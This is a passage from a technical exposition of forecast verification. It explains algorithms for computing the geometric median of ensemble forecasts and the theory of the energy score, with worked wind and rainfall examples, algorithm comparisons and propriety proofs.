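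Beck and Sabach consider accidental hits of this kind irrelevant in practice. The starting point needs more care. Software often starts at the componentwise median, which coincides with a member whenever that member is in the middle for every component. With rainfall at two stations, for example, the componentwise median is (0, 0) whenever more than half of the members are dry at each station, and at least one member is then dry at both.

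Vardi and Zhang solved the problem with a small change. Let y be the current guess and k the number of members located exactly at y, which is usually zero. Let R be the sum of the unit arrows from y to all the other members,

R = Σ (xᵢ − y)/‖xᵢ − y‖, over members with xᵢ ≠ y,

and let r be its length, which measures the pull of the other members on y. Let T be the weighted average from Weiszfeld's algorithm, again without the members at y. The rule has two cases:

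- If r ≤ k, then y is the geometric median and the calculation stops.
- If r > k, the next guess is (1 − k/r) T + (k/r) y.

When no member is at y, k is zero and the next guess is T, as in the original algorithm. When there are members at y, the next guess lies part of the way from y to T.

In the triangle with y = (0, 0), the pull r = 1.414 exceeds k = 1, so the guess has to move. The two other members are equally far away, so T is their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and the next guess is (1 − 1/1.414) × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.146, 0.146). The summed distance falls from 2.000 to 1.939. Ordinary steps then bring both coordinates to 0.162, 0.174 and 0.185, approaching 0.211 from below.

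Vardi and Zhang proved that the summed distance falls at every step until the guess is the median. The guess therefore never returns to a member it has left, and the algorithm converges from every starting point, as long as the members do not all lie on one line.

### A reported correction to the formula

In *A Comparison of Algorithms for the Multivariate L1-Median* (2010, published in *Computational Statistics* in 2012), Fritz, Filzmoser and Croux report that the original algorithm crashes when several data points coincide with the current guess. They restate Vardi and Zhang's k as 1 if the guess is on a data point and 0 otherwise, then replace it with the number of data points at the guess.

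The correction is right, but it is unnecessary for Vardi and Zhang's paper. They define the data as distinct points, each with a weight called its multiplicity, and their k is the multiplicity of the point at y. If two identical ensemble members lie at y, k is 2, as in the corrected version. The 0-or-1 rule is an error only if a program receives the identical members as separate rows of data.

Programmers who work from a restatement of the formula should still check that k counts every member at the current guess. Suppose an ensemble has two calm members at (0, 0) and two others at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pull on (0, 0) is 1.414, which is less than k = 2, so the calm forecast is the median. If k is set to 1, the test fails and the next guess is (0.146, 0.146), where the summed distance is 2.146, compared with 2.000 at (0, 0).

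### Other ways to avoid infinite weights

Another common safeguard is to set a minimum distance in the weights. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining the ratings of a panel of language models, uses the weight 1/max(‖xᵢ − m‖, η), where η is a small positive number. This prevents division by zero, but a guess that starts on a member moves away from it very slowly. With η = 10⁻⁶ in the triangle, the first step from (0, 0) moves each coordinate by about one millionth. After that, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1.414 per step, so the coordinates take about 35 steps to reach 0.1. Vardi and Zhang's rule moves them past 0.1 in one step.

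Two papers extend the idea of stepping off a data point to related problems. *A De-singularity Subgradient Approach for the Extended Weber Location Problem* (2024) covers sums of distances, each raised to a power of at least 1 and less than 2. As the power rises from 1 towards 2, the solution moves from the geometric median towards the mean. *De-singularity Subgradient for the q-th-Powered ℓp-Norm Weber Location Problem* (2024) also allows other measures of distance. Both papers prove convergence.

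### Speed of convergence

In the triangle, each step eventually multiplies the error by 0.683, so each additional correct decimal digit takes about six steps. Twelve steps from the mean are enough to bring the error in each coordinate below 0.001.

For any direction, we can average the squared cosines of the angles between it and the arrows from the median to the members, using the weights wᵢ. This factor is the largest such average over all directions. If the members are scattered evenly around the median in p dimensions, the average is 1/p in every direction, so each step halves the error with two components and divides it by 100 with 100 components. If the components depend strongly on one another, the members lie close to a line, the squared cosines along it are close to 1 and convergence is slow.

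If the median is itself a member, each step close to it multiplies the remaining distance by about r, the pull of the other members on it. Katz showed in 1974 that the distance in this case can shrink by a constant factor per step, or faster or slower than that. It shrinks more slowly when r is exactly 1. For example, the members (0, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866) form a triangle with a 120-degree angle at (0, 0), which is the median. Starting from the mean, the guess is still 0.0065 from the median after 100 steps and 0.0007 after 1,000.

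*RoPoLL* credits Vardi and Zhang with a proof that the error shrinks by a constant factor whenever the members are not on one line. Vardi and Zhang prove convergence but give no rate, and the 120-degree triangle is a counterexample to the constant-factor claim.

The slow case has little effect on a forecast score because the summed distance is nearly flat around the median in that case. A guess that is off by 0.0065 has a summed distance only 0.00003 above the minimum of 2.

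Beck and Sabach proved a guarantee for every case where the median is not at a member. With a suitable starting point, the summed distance after k steps exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by k. The constant depends on the data and can be much larger than necessary. In the triangle, the guarantee puts the excess below 0.1 per cent only after more than 450 steps, but the actual calculation gets there in three. They also developed an accelerated version that uses the last two guesses to choose the next. It replaces the pointed tip of each distance function with a smooth bowl too small to affect the median. Its guaranteed excess falls in proportion to 1/k².

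A simpler way to speed up the algorithm is to lengthen its steps. In 1978 Ostresh proved that it still converges if each step is up to twice as long, provided the data points are handled suitably. Starting from the mean of the triangle, doubled steps give 0.225, 0.216 and 0.213, compared with 0.279, 0.253 and 0.238 for ordinary steps.

### Starting values and stopping rules

The usual starting values are the mean and the componentwise median. Beck and Sabach instead recommend calculating the summed distance at every member and applying the test r ≤ k to the member with the lowest sum. If that member passes, it is the geometric median. If not, one Vardi and Zhang step away from it gives the starting point. This point has a lower summed distance than any member, and the sum never rises afterwards, so no later guess can coincide with a member. In the triangle, the member with the lowest sum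 is (0, 0), and the starting point is (0.146, 0.146). An ensemble of 50 has 1,225 pairs of members, so the extra work is small.

Programs use different stopping rules. Those that Fritz and colleagues examined check the relative change in the summed distance, the slope, or the absolute or relative change in the guess. The R function by Fritz and Filzmoser, documented in *l1median*, starts at the componentwise median and takes at most 200 steps, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A MATLAB routine on PhysioNet, a repository of medical data and software, stops when two successive guesses are less than 10⁻⁸ apart.

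A tolerance relative to the size of the guess is awkward for wind because it becomes extremely strict when the median is close to calm. The remaining error can also be much larger than the last step. If each step multiplies the error by ρ, the remaining error is about ρ/(1 − ρ) times the last step. This ratio is 2.2 in the triangle and 99 when ρ is 0.99.

Because the summed distance is convex, its value at the current guess exceeds the minimum by at most r times the distance to the farthest member. After five steps in the triangle, r is 0.030 and the farthest member is 0.809 away, so the excess is at most 0.024, or 1.3 per cent. The true excess is 0.0002, so a program that stops when the bound is small enough would take more steps than necessary.

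Forecast verification does not require a very precise median. By the triangle inequality, a median that is off by some distance changes the Euclidean error of the forecast by at most that distance. An accuracy of 0.001 metres per second is far finer than that of any wind measurement and has no visible effect on an average score.

### Newton-type methods and the comparison by Fritz and colleagues

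Weiszfeld's algorithm uses only the slope of the summed distance. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which is the matrix

H = Σ (1/dᵢ)(I − uᵢuᵢᵀ),

where dᵢ is the distance to member i, uᵢ is the unit arrow towards it and I is the identity matrix. The method fits a quadratic bowl to the function at the current guess and jumps to the bottom of it. Two Newton steps from the mean of the triangle give 0.226 and 0.2116. Weiszfeld's algorithm needs about 15 steps for the same accuracy. But the fit is poor near a member, where the function has a sharp point, so practical versions check each jump and shorten it if the summed distance has not fallen. With many components the matrix is also expensive, and quasi-Newton methods estimate it from the slopes at successive guesses.

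Fritz and colleagues compared six algorithms, all called from the R package pcaPP. Two were designed for this problem, one by Vardi and Zhang and one by Hössjer and Croux. Hössjer and Croux's algorithm moves in the steepest downhill direction and halves the step until the summed distance falls. The remaining four are general optimisation routines. NLM is a Newton-type method with an estimated curvature matrix, BFGS is a quasi-Newton method, the conjugate gradient method uses slopes but stores no matrix, and Nelder–Mead uses only function values.

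Most of the simulated data sets had 1,000 observations of 100 variables, with normal or lognormal distributions and up to 40 per cent outliers. The researchers generated 100 data sets for each setting and recorded the median running time and the 95 per cent quantile of the deviation, which is the gap between an algorithm's summed distance and the lowest that any algorithm found. Because the algorithms have different stopping rules, the researchers first searched for the tolerance at which each reached its best precision, then made most of these tolerances 1,000 times smaller.

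Their running times, in seconds, show how much the data matter.

| Data | BFGS | Conjugate gradient | NLM | Vardi and Zhang | Hössjer and Croux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent variables | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Lognormal, independent variables, 40% outliers | 0.109 | 0.297 | 0.078 | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.219 |
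| Normal, correlation 0.99 | 0.125 | 0.344 | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.688 |
| More than half of the points identical (normal data) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Vardi and Zhang's algorithm was as fast as NLM for independent normal variables but six times slower at a correlation of 0.99, as expected, since dependence slows its convergence. NLM took nearly the same time throughout. When more than half of the points were identical, the other methods in the table stopped at once, while NLM kept iterating.

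Nelder–Mead, which the table omits, was the only clear failure. It reached the 500-iteration limit in nearly every setting, with deviations of 115 to 147 for independent normal data. These deviations are still only about 0.2 per cent of the minimum, which is about 71,000 for the data without outliers.

Fritz and colleagues recommend NLM as fast, stable and the most precise method. The evidence for its speed and stability is good. On six real data sets of chemical concentrations in soil, each in original and logarithmic form, it was the fastest or tied for fastest in 10 of the 12 runs. The ranking by precision matters less, because for practical purposes every method except Nelder–Mead found the same point. BFGS, for example, appears less precise than the leading methods because of deviations such as 1.46 × 10⁻¹¹, which is the smallest difference that standard double-precision arithmetic can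 represent between numbers near 71,000.

The study also included data with fewer observations than variables, as when a 50-member ensemble forecasts a field of thousands of grid points. The geometric median always lies in the space that the members span, so one can rotate the data into a space with no more dimensions than there are members, find the median there and rotate it back. Fritz and colleagues did this for 10 observations of 100 variables. NLM's results with and without the reduction differed by less than 10⁻¹⁰, the closest agreement of any method.

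Besides pcaPP, R users can use `spatial.median` in the package ICSNP, which uses Vardi and Zhang's algorithm, or Maechler's `L1median` in the package robustX, which offers several methods. The pcaPP versions of Vardi and Zhang's and Hössjer and Croux's algorithms have a separate tolerance to decide whether the guess coincides with a data point, because rounding errors make a test for exact equality unreliable.

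### Cone programming and a nearly linear algorithm

A general-purpose solver can also compute the geometric median. It minimises Σ αᵢ subject to ‖m − xᵢ‖ ≤ αᵢ, with one extra variable αᵢ for each member xᵢ. At the solution every αᵢ equals the distance from m to xᵢ, so m is the geometric median. Each constraint defines a cone, so this is a second-order cone programme, a standard class of problems with reliable software. The solvers usually use interior-point methods, which add a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the allowed region to keep the search inside, then reduce the penalty's influence in stages. The sharp points of the distances cause no trouble because the distances no longer appear in the function being minimised.

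In the standard theory of these methods, the number of stages grows with the square root of the number of points n. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reduced this to the logarithm of n. It showed that when the influence of the penalty changes by a constant factor, the solution can move far in only one direction. The paper's algorithm finds that direction, searches along it and finishes with ordinary downhill steps. It takes time proportional to nd log³(n/ε), where d is the number of components, to find a point whose summed distance is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. Reading the data alone takes time proportional to nd.

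The same paper gives a second algorithm for rough answers, which uses a random sample of the points and takes time proportional to d/ε², however many points there are. For an accuracy of 1 per cent, 1/ε² is 10,000, so this helps only with data sets far larger than a weather ensemble. The running times given for both algorithms leave out constant factors, which matter more than growth rates for an ensemble of 50 members.

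### Very large samples and data streams

Weiszfeld's algorithm uses every data point in every step, whereas the method in *Efficient and fast estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces* (Cardot, Cénac and Zitt, 2011) uses each point once. When observation n + 1 arrives, the current guess moves a distance γₙ towards it, however far away it is. This distance is γₙ = c/n^α, with α between 0.5 and 1, so the steps shrink as more data arrive. The estimate is the average of all the guesses so far. This is an averaged stochastic gradient method, because the unit vector from the current guess towards a random observation is, on average, the negative gradient of the expected distance.

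They proved that, for large samples, this estimate has the same distribution around the true median as the exact median of the sample. Their simulations with three-component normal data were consistent with this. With 2,000 observations, the median error was 0.06 both for their method with c between 5 and 50 and for Vardi and Zhang's algorithm. Their method was much less accurate with c = 0.2, where the error was 0.35. They also ran the method from 10 random starting points and kept the best result.

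With 1,000 observations, the averaged method was about 30 times faster than the Vardi and Zhang method. Both programs were written in R, and the Vardi and Zhang program could process only 150 observations of three components in one second. Fritz and colleagues' compiled version took 0.062 seconds for 1,000 observations of 100 components. The computers differed, but the gap between the R and compiled versions is so large that much of the averaged method's speed advantage probably came from the R code rather than the method.

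The memory saving is more certain. Cardot and colleagues analysed whether each of 5,423 French television viewers was watching during each of the 86,400 seconds of a day. Their method finished in under a minute, while the Vardi and Zhang program ran out of memory.

Recent work has concentrated on similarly demanding settings. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) uses the averaged method for data that arrive continuously, because Weiszfeld's algorithm must restart whenever new points arrive. *Coreset for Robust Geometric Median* (2025) studies small weighted subsets that can replace a large data set in a version of the problem that excludes a given number of outliers. Weiszfeld's algorithm is still a normal choice for data sets that fit in memory, and both *Geometric Median Matching* and RoPoLL use it.

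### What forecast verification requires

Verification involves many small problems, because each forecast case has its own ensemble and median. Daily wind forecasts for 100 stations over a year make 36,500 cases. With 50 members and 30 steps per case, Weiszfeld's algorithm calculates about 55 million distances, which takes a modern computer around a second in compiled code. Speed is therefore rarely a reason to choose a more elaborate method. Handling special cases correctly matters more, since among thousands of ensembles, some are likely to have identical members or a member at the algorithm's starting point.

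If every ensemble member forecasts a dry day at the first of two rainfall stations, the forecasts lie on a single line and their geometric median may not be unique. A verifier should choose a convention in advance, such as the midpoint of the two middle values at the second station.

A parametric forecast with a symmetric distribution, such as a bivariate normal, needs no algorithm because its centre is the geometric median. For an asymmetric distribution, such as Baran and Möller's for wind speed and temperature, the usual approach is to draw a large sample and calculate the sample's geometric median.

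Estimating the geometric median from a sample adds random error. For two independent normal components with standard deviation 3, each coordinate of the geometric median of 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.11. This raises the expected Euclidean error only from about 3.760 to 3.762, because the expected distance is nearly flat around its minimum. With 50 draws the increase is about 0.05, or 1.3 per cent, which is as large as some differences between competing forecasts.

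An ensemble of 50 members has the same disadvantage, even if its members come from the true distribution. Its mean would do slightly better here, increasing the error by about 0.04, because the mean of a normal sample estimates the centre more accurately than the geometric median does. When a parametric forecast has a slightly lower Euclidean error than the ensemble it is based on, part of the gain may come from this difference in sampling error.

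## What is the energy score, and why does it reward the true forecast?

The Euclidean error depends on a probability forecast only through its geometric median. The energy score uses the whole distribution. For a forecast F and an outcome y, it is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X'‖,

where X and X' are independent draws from F. The first term is the mean distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second is the spread term, as in the CRPS but with straight-line distances between vectors.

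The triangle ensemble has the wind forecasts (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the wind turns out to be 2 metres per second eastward, or (2, 0), the members lie 2, 1 and 2.236 from the outcome, a mean of 1.745. The distances between members are 1, 1 and 1.414, so the nine ordered pairs (including self-pairings) have a mean distance of 0.759, and the spread term is half that, 0.379. The energy score is 1.745 − 0.379 = 1.366 metres per second.

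With one component, ‖X − y‖ is |X − y|, so the energy score is the CRPS. For a point forecast, the spread term is zero, so the energy score is the Euclidean error. A point forecast at the triangle's geometric median, (0.211, 0.211), would have scored 1.801 for the same outcome.

### Why the score needs the spread term

As in one dimension, the mean distance E‖X − y‖ would be improper on its own. However uncertain the outcome, the forecaster would minimize the expected score by putting all the probability on the geometric median, the point with the smallest expected distance to the outcome. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025), a machine-learning paper, makes the same observation for a general distance function.

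If the three winds of the triangle are equally likely, the honest forecast has an expected mean distance of 0.759, and a forecast that puts all its probability on the geometric median has one of 0.644. The spread term in the energy score reverses the order by lowering the honest forecast's expected score to 0.379, while the point forecast's stays at 0.644.

When the outcome is normally distributed, forecasting its true distribution gives an expected energy score 29 per cent below that of the best point forecast, as with the CRPS. This holds for any number of components and any correlations between them, because the difference between two independent draws has the same distribution as √2 times the deviation of one draw from the mean. For two independent components with standard deviation 3, the expected score is 2.659 for the true distribution and 3.760 for the best point forecast.

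### The expected loss from a wrong forecast

Let G be the true distribution, with independent draws Y and Y', and let X and X' be independent draws from the forecast F. The expected score of the forecast is

S(F, G) = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X'‖.

For a forecaster who reports G, both terms contain the same mean distance, so

S(G, G) = E‖Y − Y'‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y'‖ = ½ E‖Y − Y'‖.

This is the score that even a perfect forecaster expects, and it measures how uncertain the outcome is. Statisticians call E‖Y − Y'‖ the multivariate Gini mean difference, as *Dependence uncertainty bounds for the energy score* (2020) points out, although some include a constant factor. Subtracting the two expected scores gives the expected loss from forecasting F instead of G:

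S(F, G) − S(G, G) = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X'‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y'‖.

The right-hand side is half of the energy distance,

D(F, G) = E‖X − Y‖ + E‖X' − Y'‖ − E‖X − X'‖ − E‖Y − Y'‖.

The first two terms are equal, so many authors write their sum as 2E‖X − Y‖. Suppose the three winds of the triangle are equally likely, but a forecaster leaves out the northward wind and gives a 50 per cent chance each to (0, 0) and (1, 0). Then E‖X − Y‖ is 0.736 and the forecast's spread term is 0.25, so the expected score is 0.486. The true forecast has an expected score of 0.379, which is better by 0.106.

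The energy score is proper if D is never negative, and strictly proper if D is also zero only when F = G. D is never negative if the mean distance between a draw from F and a draw from G is always at least the average of the mean distance between two independent draws from F and the mean distance between two independent draws from G. This inequality is plausible but not obvious, and it fails for some other distance measures.

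### An average of the CRPS over all directions

One proof reduces the problem to one dimension by taking the component of the wind along a single direction in the plane. A vector v that makes an angle θ with that direction has a component of size ‖v‖ |cos θ|. The average of |cos θ| over all directions is 2/π, so the length of a vector is π/2 times the average size of its component over all directions.

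Applying this to every distance in the energy score gives

ES(F, y) = (π/2) × the average, over all directions, of the CRPS for the component in that direction.

In the example with the outcome (2, 0), the CRPS is 1.444 for the eastward component, 0.111 for the northward one, 0.786 for the north-eastward one and 1.100 for the south-eastward one. The average of these four, 0.860, times π/2 is 1.351. Averaging over all directions instead gives the exact energy score, 1.366. The same argument holds with more than two components, but with a different constant in place of π/2.

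The CRPS is proper in every direction, so its average over directions is proper too. A forecast can match the expected score of the truth only if it has the correct distribution along every direction, and Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that these one-dimensional distributions determine the joint distribution. The diagonal directions make the energy score respond to errors in dependence, because the spread of the north-eastward component depends on how the eastward and northward components vary together.

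### The energy distance and characteristic functions

The standard proof uses the characteristic function of a distribution,

φ(t) = E[cos(t·X) + i sin(t·X)],

where t is a vector with as many components as X and t·X is their scalar product. Each t describes a wave across the space of outcomes. The direction of t is the direction in which the wave travels, and its length is the frequency. The characteristic function records the average height of every such wave over the distribution, and no two distributions have the same one.

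The link to distances is an integral that Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, evaluate for any vector v with d components:

∫ (1 − cos(t·v)) / ‖t‖^(d+1) dt = c ‖v‖.

The result is proportional to the length of v. Rotating the axes so that v lies along the first one does not change the integral, and substituting t = s/‖v‖ then brings out a factor of ‖v‖. The remaining integral is a constant c that is the same for every v. With two components, c = 2π.

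Expanding the squared difference of two characteristic functions gives

|φ_F(t) − φ_G(t)|² = E[2(1 − cos t·(X − Y)) − (1 − cos t·(X − X')) − (1 − cos t·(Y − Y'))].

Now divide by ‖t‖^(d+1) and integrate. Each cosine term turns into a distance, and the sum is the energy distance:

D(F, G) = (1/c) ∫ |φ_F(t) − φ_G(t)|² / ‖t‖^(d+1) dt.

The integrand is a square divided by a positive number, so D cannot be negative. If D is zero, the two characteristic functions must agree at every t, because they are continuous and a difference at one point would extend to nearby points and make D positive. Then F and G are the same distribution, so the energy score is strictly proper.

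The forecast that left out the northward wind produces a gap at t = (0, π). There the wave has height 1 for calm and for the eastward wind, and −1 for the northward wind, so its average is 1/3 over the true distribution but 1 over the forecast.

The weight 1/‖t‖^(d+1) is largest at low frequencies. With two components, doubling the frequency divides the weight by eight. Broad differences between two distributions, such as a shift of the centre, therefore contribute more than differences in fine detail. Waghmare and Ziegel show that other scores of the same general type weight the frequencies differently.

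### What leaves the score unchanged

Shifting the forecast and the outcome by the same vector does not change the energy score, and neither does rotating or reflecting both, so the runway axes in the earlier example give the same score as the compass axes. Multiplying all components by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, as with the CRPS, but rescaling only one component can change the ranking of forecasts.

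Székely and Rizzo ask which other weights w(t) could replace 1/‖t‖^(d+1) and still give a distance with these properties. Invariance under rotation requires w to depend only on the length of t. The distance must also be multiplied by a when the data are multiplied by a positive number a, and a change of variables shows that this requires w(t/a) = a^(d+1) w(t). Among continuous positive weights, only constant multiples of 1/‖t‖^(d+1) satisfy both conditions. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeats this result as a reason to prefer the energy distance.

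### Origins

Gábor Székely presented the idea in lectures in Budapest, the Soviet Union and the United States from the mid-1980s. The name refers to Newton's gravitational potential energy. Székely and Rizzo compare observations to heavenly bodies governed by a "statistical potential energy", which is zero exactly when a hypothesis about their distribution is true.

Székely and Rizzo started from a distance that Harald Cramér proposed in 1928, the integrated squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. In one dimension it equals half the energy distance, and the CRPS is the case where one of the distributions puts all its probability on a single value. Extended directly to vectors, Cramér's distance depends on the orientation of the axes. Székely and Rizzo avoided this by extending the formula that uses distances between points instead.

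Székely had written down a proof for one dimension by 1989. One consequence, which was a problem in a 1990 Hungarian college contest, is that E|X + X'| is never less than E|X − X'| when X and X' are independent draws from the same distribution. Several Russian, German and Austrian mathematicians also proved versions of the inequality. Baringhaus and Franz (2004) used the distance to test whether two samples of vectors come from the same distribution.

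Gneiting and Raftery turned the energy distance into a score for forecasts in a 2005 report, which became a journal article in 2007. A forecast F is compared with a single outcome y, so the second distribution puts all its probability on y. Two draws from that distribution are always zero apart, so half the energy distance between it and F is E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X'‖, where X and X' are independent draws from F. This is the energy score. To show that it is strictly proper, they cite a theorem that Székely published in 2003 and add a more general argument.

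### The exponent β

Gneiting and Raftery define a whole family of energy scores, with each distance raised to a power β:

ES_β(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X'‖^β.

For every β between 0 and 2, the score is strictly proper among distributions for which E‖X‖^β is finite. The proof is the same, except that the weight in the integral is 1/‖t‖^(d+β). *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) calls β = 1 the common choice in practice. It is also the only choice that gives the score the same unit as the data.

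At β = 2 the score is no longer strictly proper. Let μ be the mean of the forecast and V the sum of the variances of its components. Then E‖X − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + V, and ½E‖X − X'‖² = V. Subtracting the second from the first leaves ‖μ − y‖², the squared error of the mean, so the score does not depend on the forecast's spread, its shape or the dependence between its components.

The loss of information is gradual. Suppose again that the three winds of the triangle are equally likely. We can compare the true forecast with one that puts all its probability on their mean, (0.333, 0.333).

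| β | Expected score, honest forecast | Expected score, mean as a certainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.804 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.654 | 0.275 |
| 1.5 | 0.409 | 0.537 | 0.128 |
| 1.9 | 0.437 | 0.461 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0 |

When β = 2, the expected loss from issuing a forecast other than the true distribution is the squared distance between their means. This is never negative, so the score is proper. But a forecast with the right mean and the wrong spread has no loss, so the score is not strictly proper. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states both results correctly, while *Dependence uncertainty bounds for the energy score* excludes β = 2 on the mistaken ground that the score is not proper.

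Values of β below 1 are useful for distributions with very heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no finite mean, so E|X − y| is infinite. Gneiting and Raftery note that the characteristic-function formula still defines a score for every distribution. For a Cauchy forecast and any single outcome, that score is finite at β = 1. But if the outcomes also come from a Cauchy distribution, the expected score is infinite for every forecast, so it cannot separate the true forecast from the others, as a strictly proper score must. With β = 0.5, all the expectations are finite. Pic and colleagues recommend a small β for such cases.

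For data with finite variance, the choice of exponent seems to matter less. Székely and Rizzo report that tests based on the energy distance and related quantities had similar power for different exponents between 0 and 2. These results are for statistical tests, and they don't establish how the exponent affects the ranking of imperfect forecasts.

### The general recipe: negative definite kernels

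The distance ‖x − x'‖ can give way to other functions g(x, x') that measure how different two outcomes are. The score is then

S(F, y) = E g(X, y) − ½ E g(X, X'),

which statisticians call a kernel score. Gneiting and Raftery proved that it is proper if g is continuous, non-negative and a negative definite kernel. This means that g is symmetric and that, for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to zero,

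Σ aᵢaⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0, summed over all pairs i and j.

Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, and let aᵢ be the forecast probability of outcome i minus its true probability. These differences add up to zero, and the double sum equals E g(X, X') + E g(Y, Y') − 2E g(X, Y). This is minus the energy distance with g in place of the straight-line distance, so the condition makes that energy distance non-negative.

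For the forecaster who left out the northward wind, the differences are 1/6 for calm, 1/6 for the eastward wind and −1/3 for the northward wind. The double sum is −0.213, and half of 0.213 is the loss of 0.106 found above. Conversely, if g is not negative definite, some pair of distributions makes the score improper.

Waghmare and Ziegel explain the condition geometrically. If a negative definite kernel g is zero for identical outcomes, we can represent each outcome as a point in another space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, so that the squared distance between two points equals g. A forecast becomes the average of the points for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected loss is the squared distance between the averages for the forecast and the truth.

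In the triangle, the new points must be 1, 1 and 1.189 apart, which are the square roots of the original distances. Three such points fit in a plane. The average of all three is 0.326 from the midpoint of the calm and eastward points, and 0.326² is again 0.106. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of distance between averages a maximum mean discrepancy. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) connects it with the energy distance.

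The geometry also makes the loss symmetric. Forecasting F when G is true incurs the same loss as forecasting G when F is true. The logarithmic score does not have this property, and Waghmare and Ziegel prove that under mild conditions only kernel scores do.

Strict propriety requires more of the kernel, since different distributions must never have the same average. Several familiar scores fit the recipe:

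- If the outcome is only yes or no, and g is 1 for different answers and 0 for equal ones, the result is the Brier score. A forecast probability p of an event that happens gets (1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)².
- The function 1 − exp(−‖x − x'‖²/λ) gives a strictly proper score that cannot exceed 1. But λ sets a length scale, so a change of unit can alter the ranking unless λ changes with it.

Energy scores don't require choosing a scale. Waghmare and Ziegel show that energy scores are, up to a constant factor, the only kernel scores that don't change when the data are shifted or rotated and that are multiplied by a power of the scaling factor when the data are rescaled.

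### Other norms

The energy score can also use other norms, ‖x‖_α = (Σ |xᵢ|^α)^(1/α). Setting α = 1 gives the city-block distance, α = 2 gives the straight-line distance, and the limit α → ∞ gives the largest absolute component. The score is proper when ‖x − x'‖_α^β is negative definite, and Gneiting and Raftery collect the results on when this holds.

| Norm | Two components | Three or more components |
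|---|---|---|
| α up to 2 | β up to α | β up to α |
| α above 2, including the largest component | β up to 1 | No β |

The table covers propriety, but strict propriety can fail at the edge of the permitted range. Waghmare and Ziegel include β = α among the strictly proper cases when α is below 2, but this is wrong with two or more components. At β = α the root and the power cancel, so the score is a sum of separate scores for the components and is unaffected by dependence between them.

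The energy score is not strictly proper if city-block distance replaces Euclidean distance. Suppose the true outcomes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability one half, and the forecast instead gives probability one half to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The mean city-block distance is 1 both within each distribution and between the two, so the wrong forecast has the same expected score as the true one. With Euclidean distance, the expected score is 0.354 for the true forecast and 0.646 for the wrong one, where lower is better. City-block distance raised to a power between 0 and 1 gives a strictly proper score.

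The largest-component norm has the same weakness in the plane when β = 1, because max(|x₁|, |x₂|) = (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2. The score is therefore a sum of separate scores along the two diagonals. Suppose the wind blows at 1 metre per second towards the north or the south, with equal chances. A forecast of 1 metre per second towards the east or the west, with equal chances, then has the same expected score as the true forecast.

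*Energy-Tweedie* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which weights the components and their combinations by a matrix. This distance equals straight-line distance after a linear change of coordinates, so the score remains strictly proper if the verifier fixes the matrix in advance.

### Directions on a circle

Wind direction is an angle, so 350 degrees is close to 10 degrees. Suppose three members forecast 350, 10 and 30 degrees and the wind comes from 0 degrees. Treating the angles as ordinary numbers gives a CRPS of 54.4 degrees, even though the forecast is good.

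Grimit, Gneiting and colleagues (2006), in *The Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Circular Variables*, replaced the absolute difference with the angular distance α(θ, θ'), the shorter way round the circle:

CRPS_circ(F, θ) = E α(Θ, θ) − ½ E α(Θ, Θ'),

where Θ and Θ' are independent draws from the forecast. In the example, the members are 10, 10 and 30 degrees from the outcome, a mean of 16.7, and the spread term is 8.9, so the score is 7.8 degrees. For a point forecast the score is the angular distance.

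They started from the formula with distances because an integral over thresholds needs a starting point on the circle. With the integral, the score of a forecast that treats all directions as equally likely would depend on the observed direction. Angular distance always gives this uniform forecast a score of 45 degrees.

In their proof of propriety, the expected loss is a sum of squared differences between the two distributions' Fourier coefficients, which play the role of the characteristic function on a circle. Only the odd-numbered coefficients appear in the sum. Two distributions that differ only in the even-numbered ones therefore have the same expected score, so the circular CRPS is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecast with equal chances for north and south scores 45 degrees for any wind direction, as does the uniform forecast. The distances from any outcome to north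 and south add up to 180 degrees, so their mean is 90, and subtracting the spread term of 45 leaves 45.

This matters for a valley where the wind blows either up or down. A strictly proper alternative is to treat each direction as a point on a circle of radius 1 and use the ordinary energy score. If the wind is equally likely to come from the north or the south, the true forecast has an expected score of 0.500 and the uniform forecast 0.637.

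Grimit and colleagues applied the circular CRPS to 361 days of wind forecasts for the North American Pacific Northwest between October 2002 and March 2004. They left out winds below 5 knots because observations of their direction are unreliable. The forecasts came from two eight-member ensembles, one of which also varied the physics of the weather model and did slightly better. For each ensemble they compared the mean direction, the raw members, a smooth distribution fitted to the members, and a distribution centred on the mean direction with a spread taken from past errors.

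The mean direction clearly scored worst. For the ensemble with varied physics, its average score 24 hours ahead ranged from below 20 degrees over the open ocean to more than 60 degrees in low-lying areas next to mountains. The raw members and the fitted distribution scored better, and about equally well. The distribution based on past errors generally scored best. Its average stayed near or below 40 degrees even in the difficult areas, although its spread at any place did not change from day to day. That spread came from errors over the same period as the test, an advantage that a real forecaster would not have had. The distribution fitted to the ensemble with varied physics scored as well as the one based on past errors only at 45 and 48 hours.

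## How is the energy score calculated for an ensemble and for a parametric forecast?

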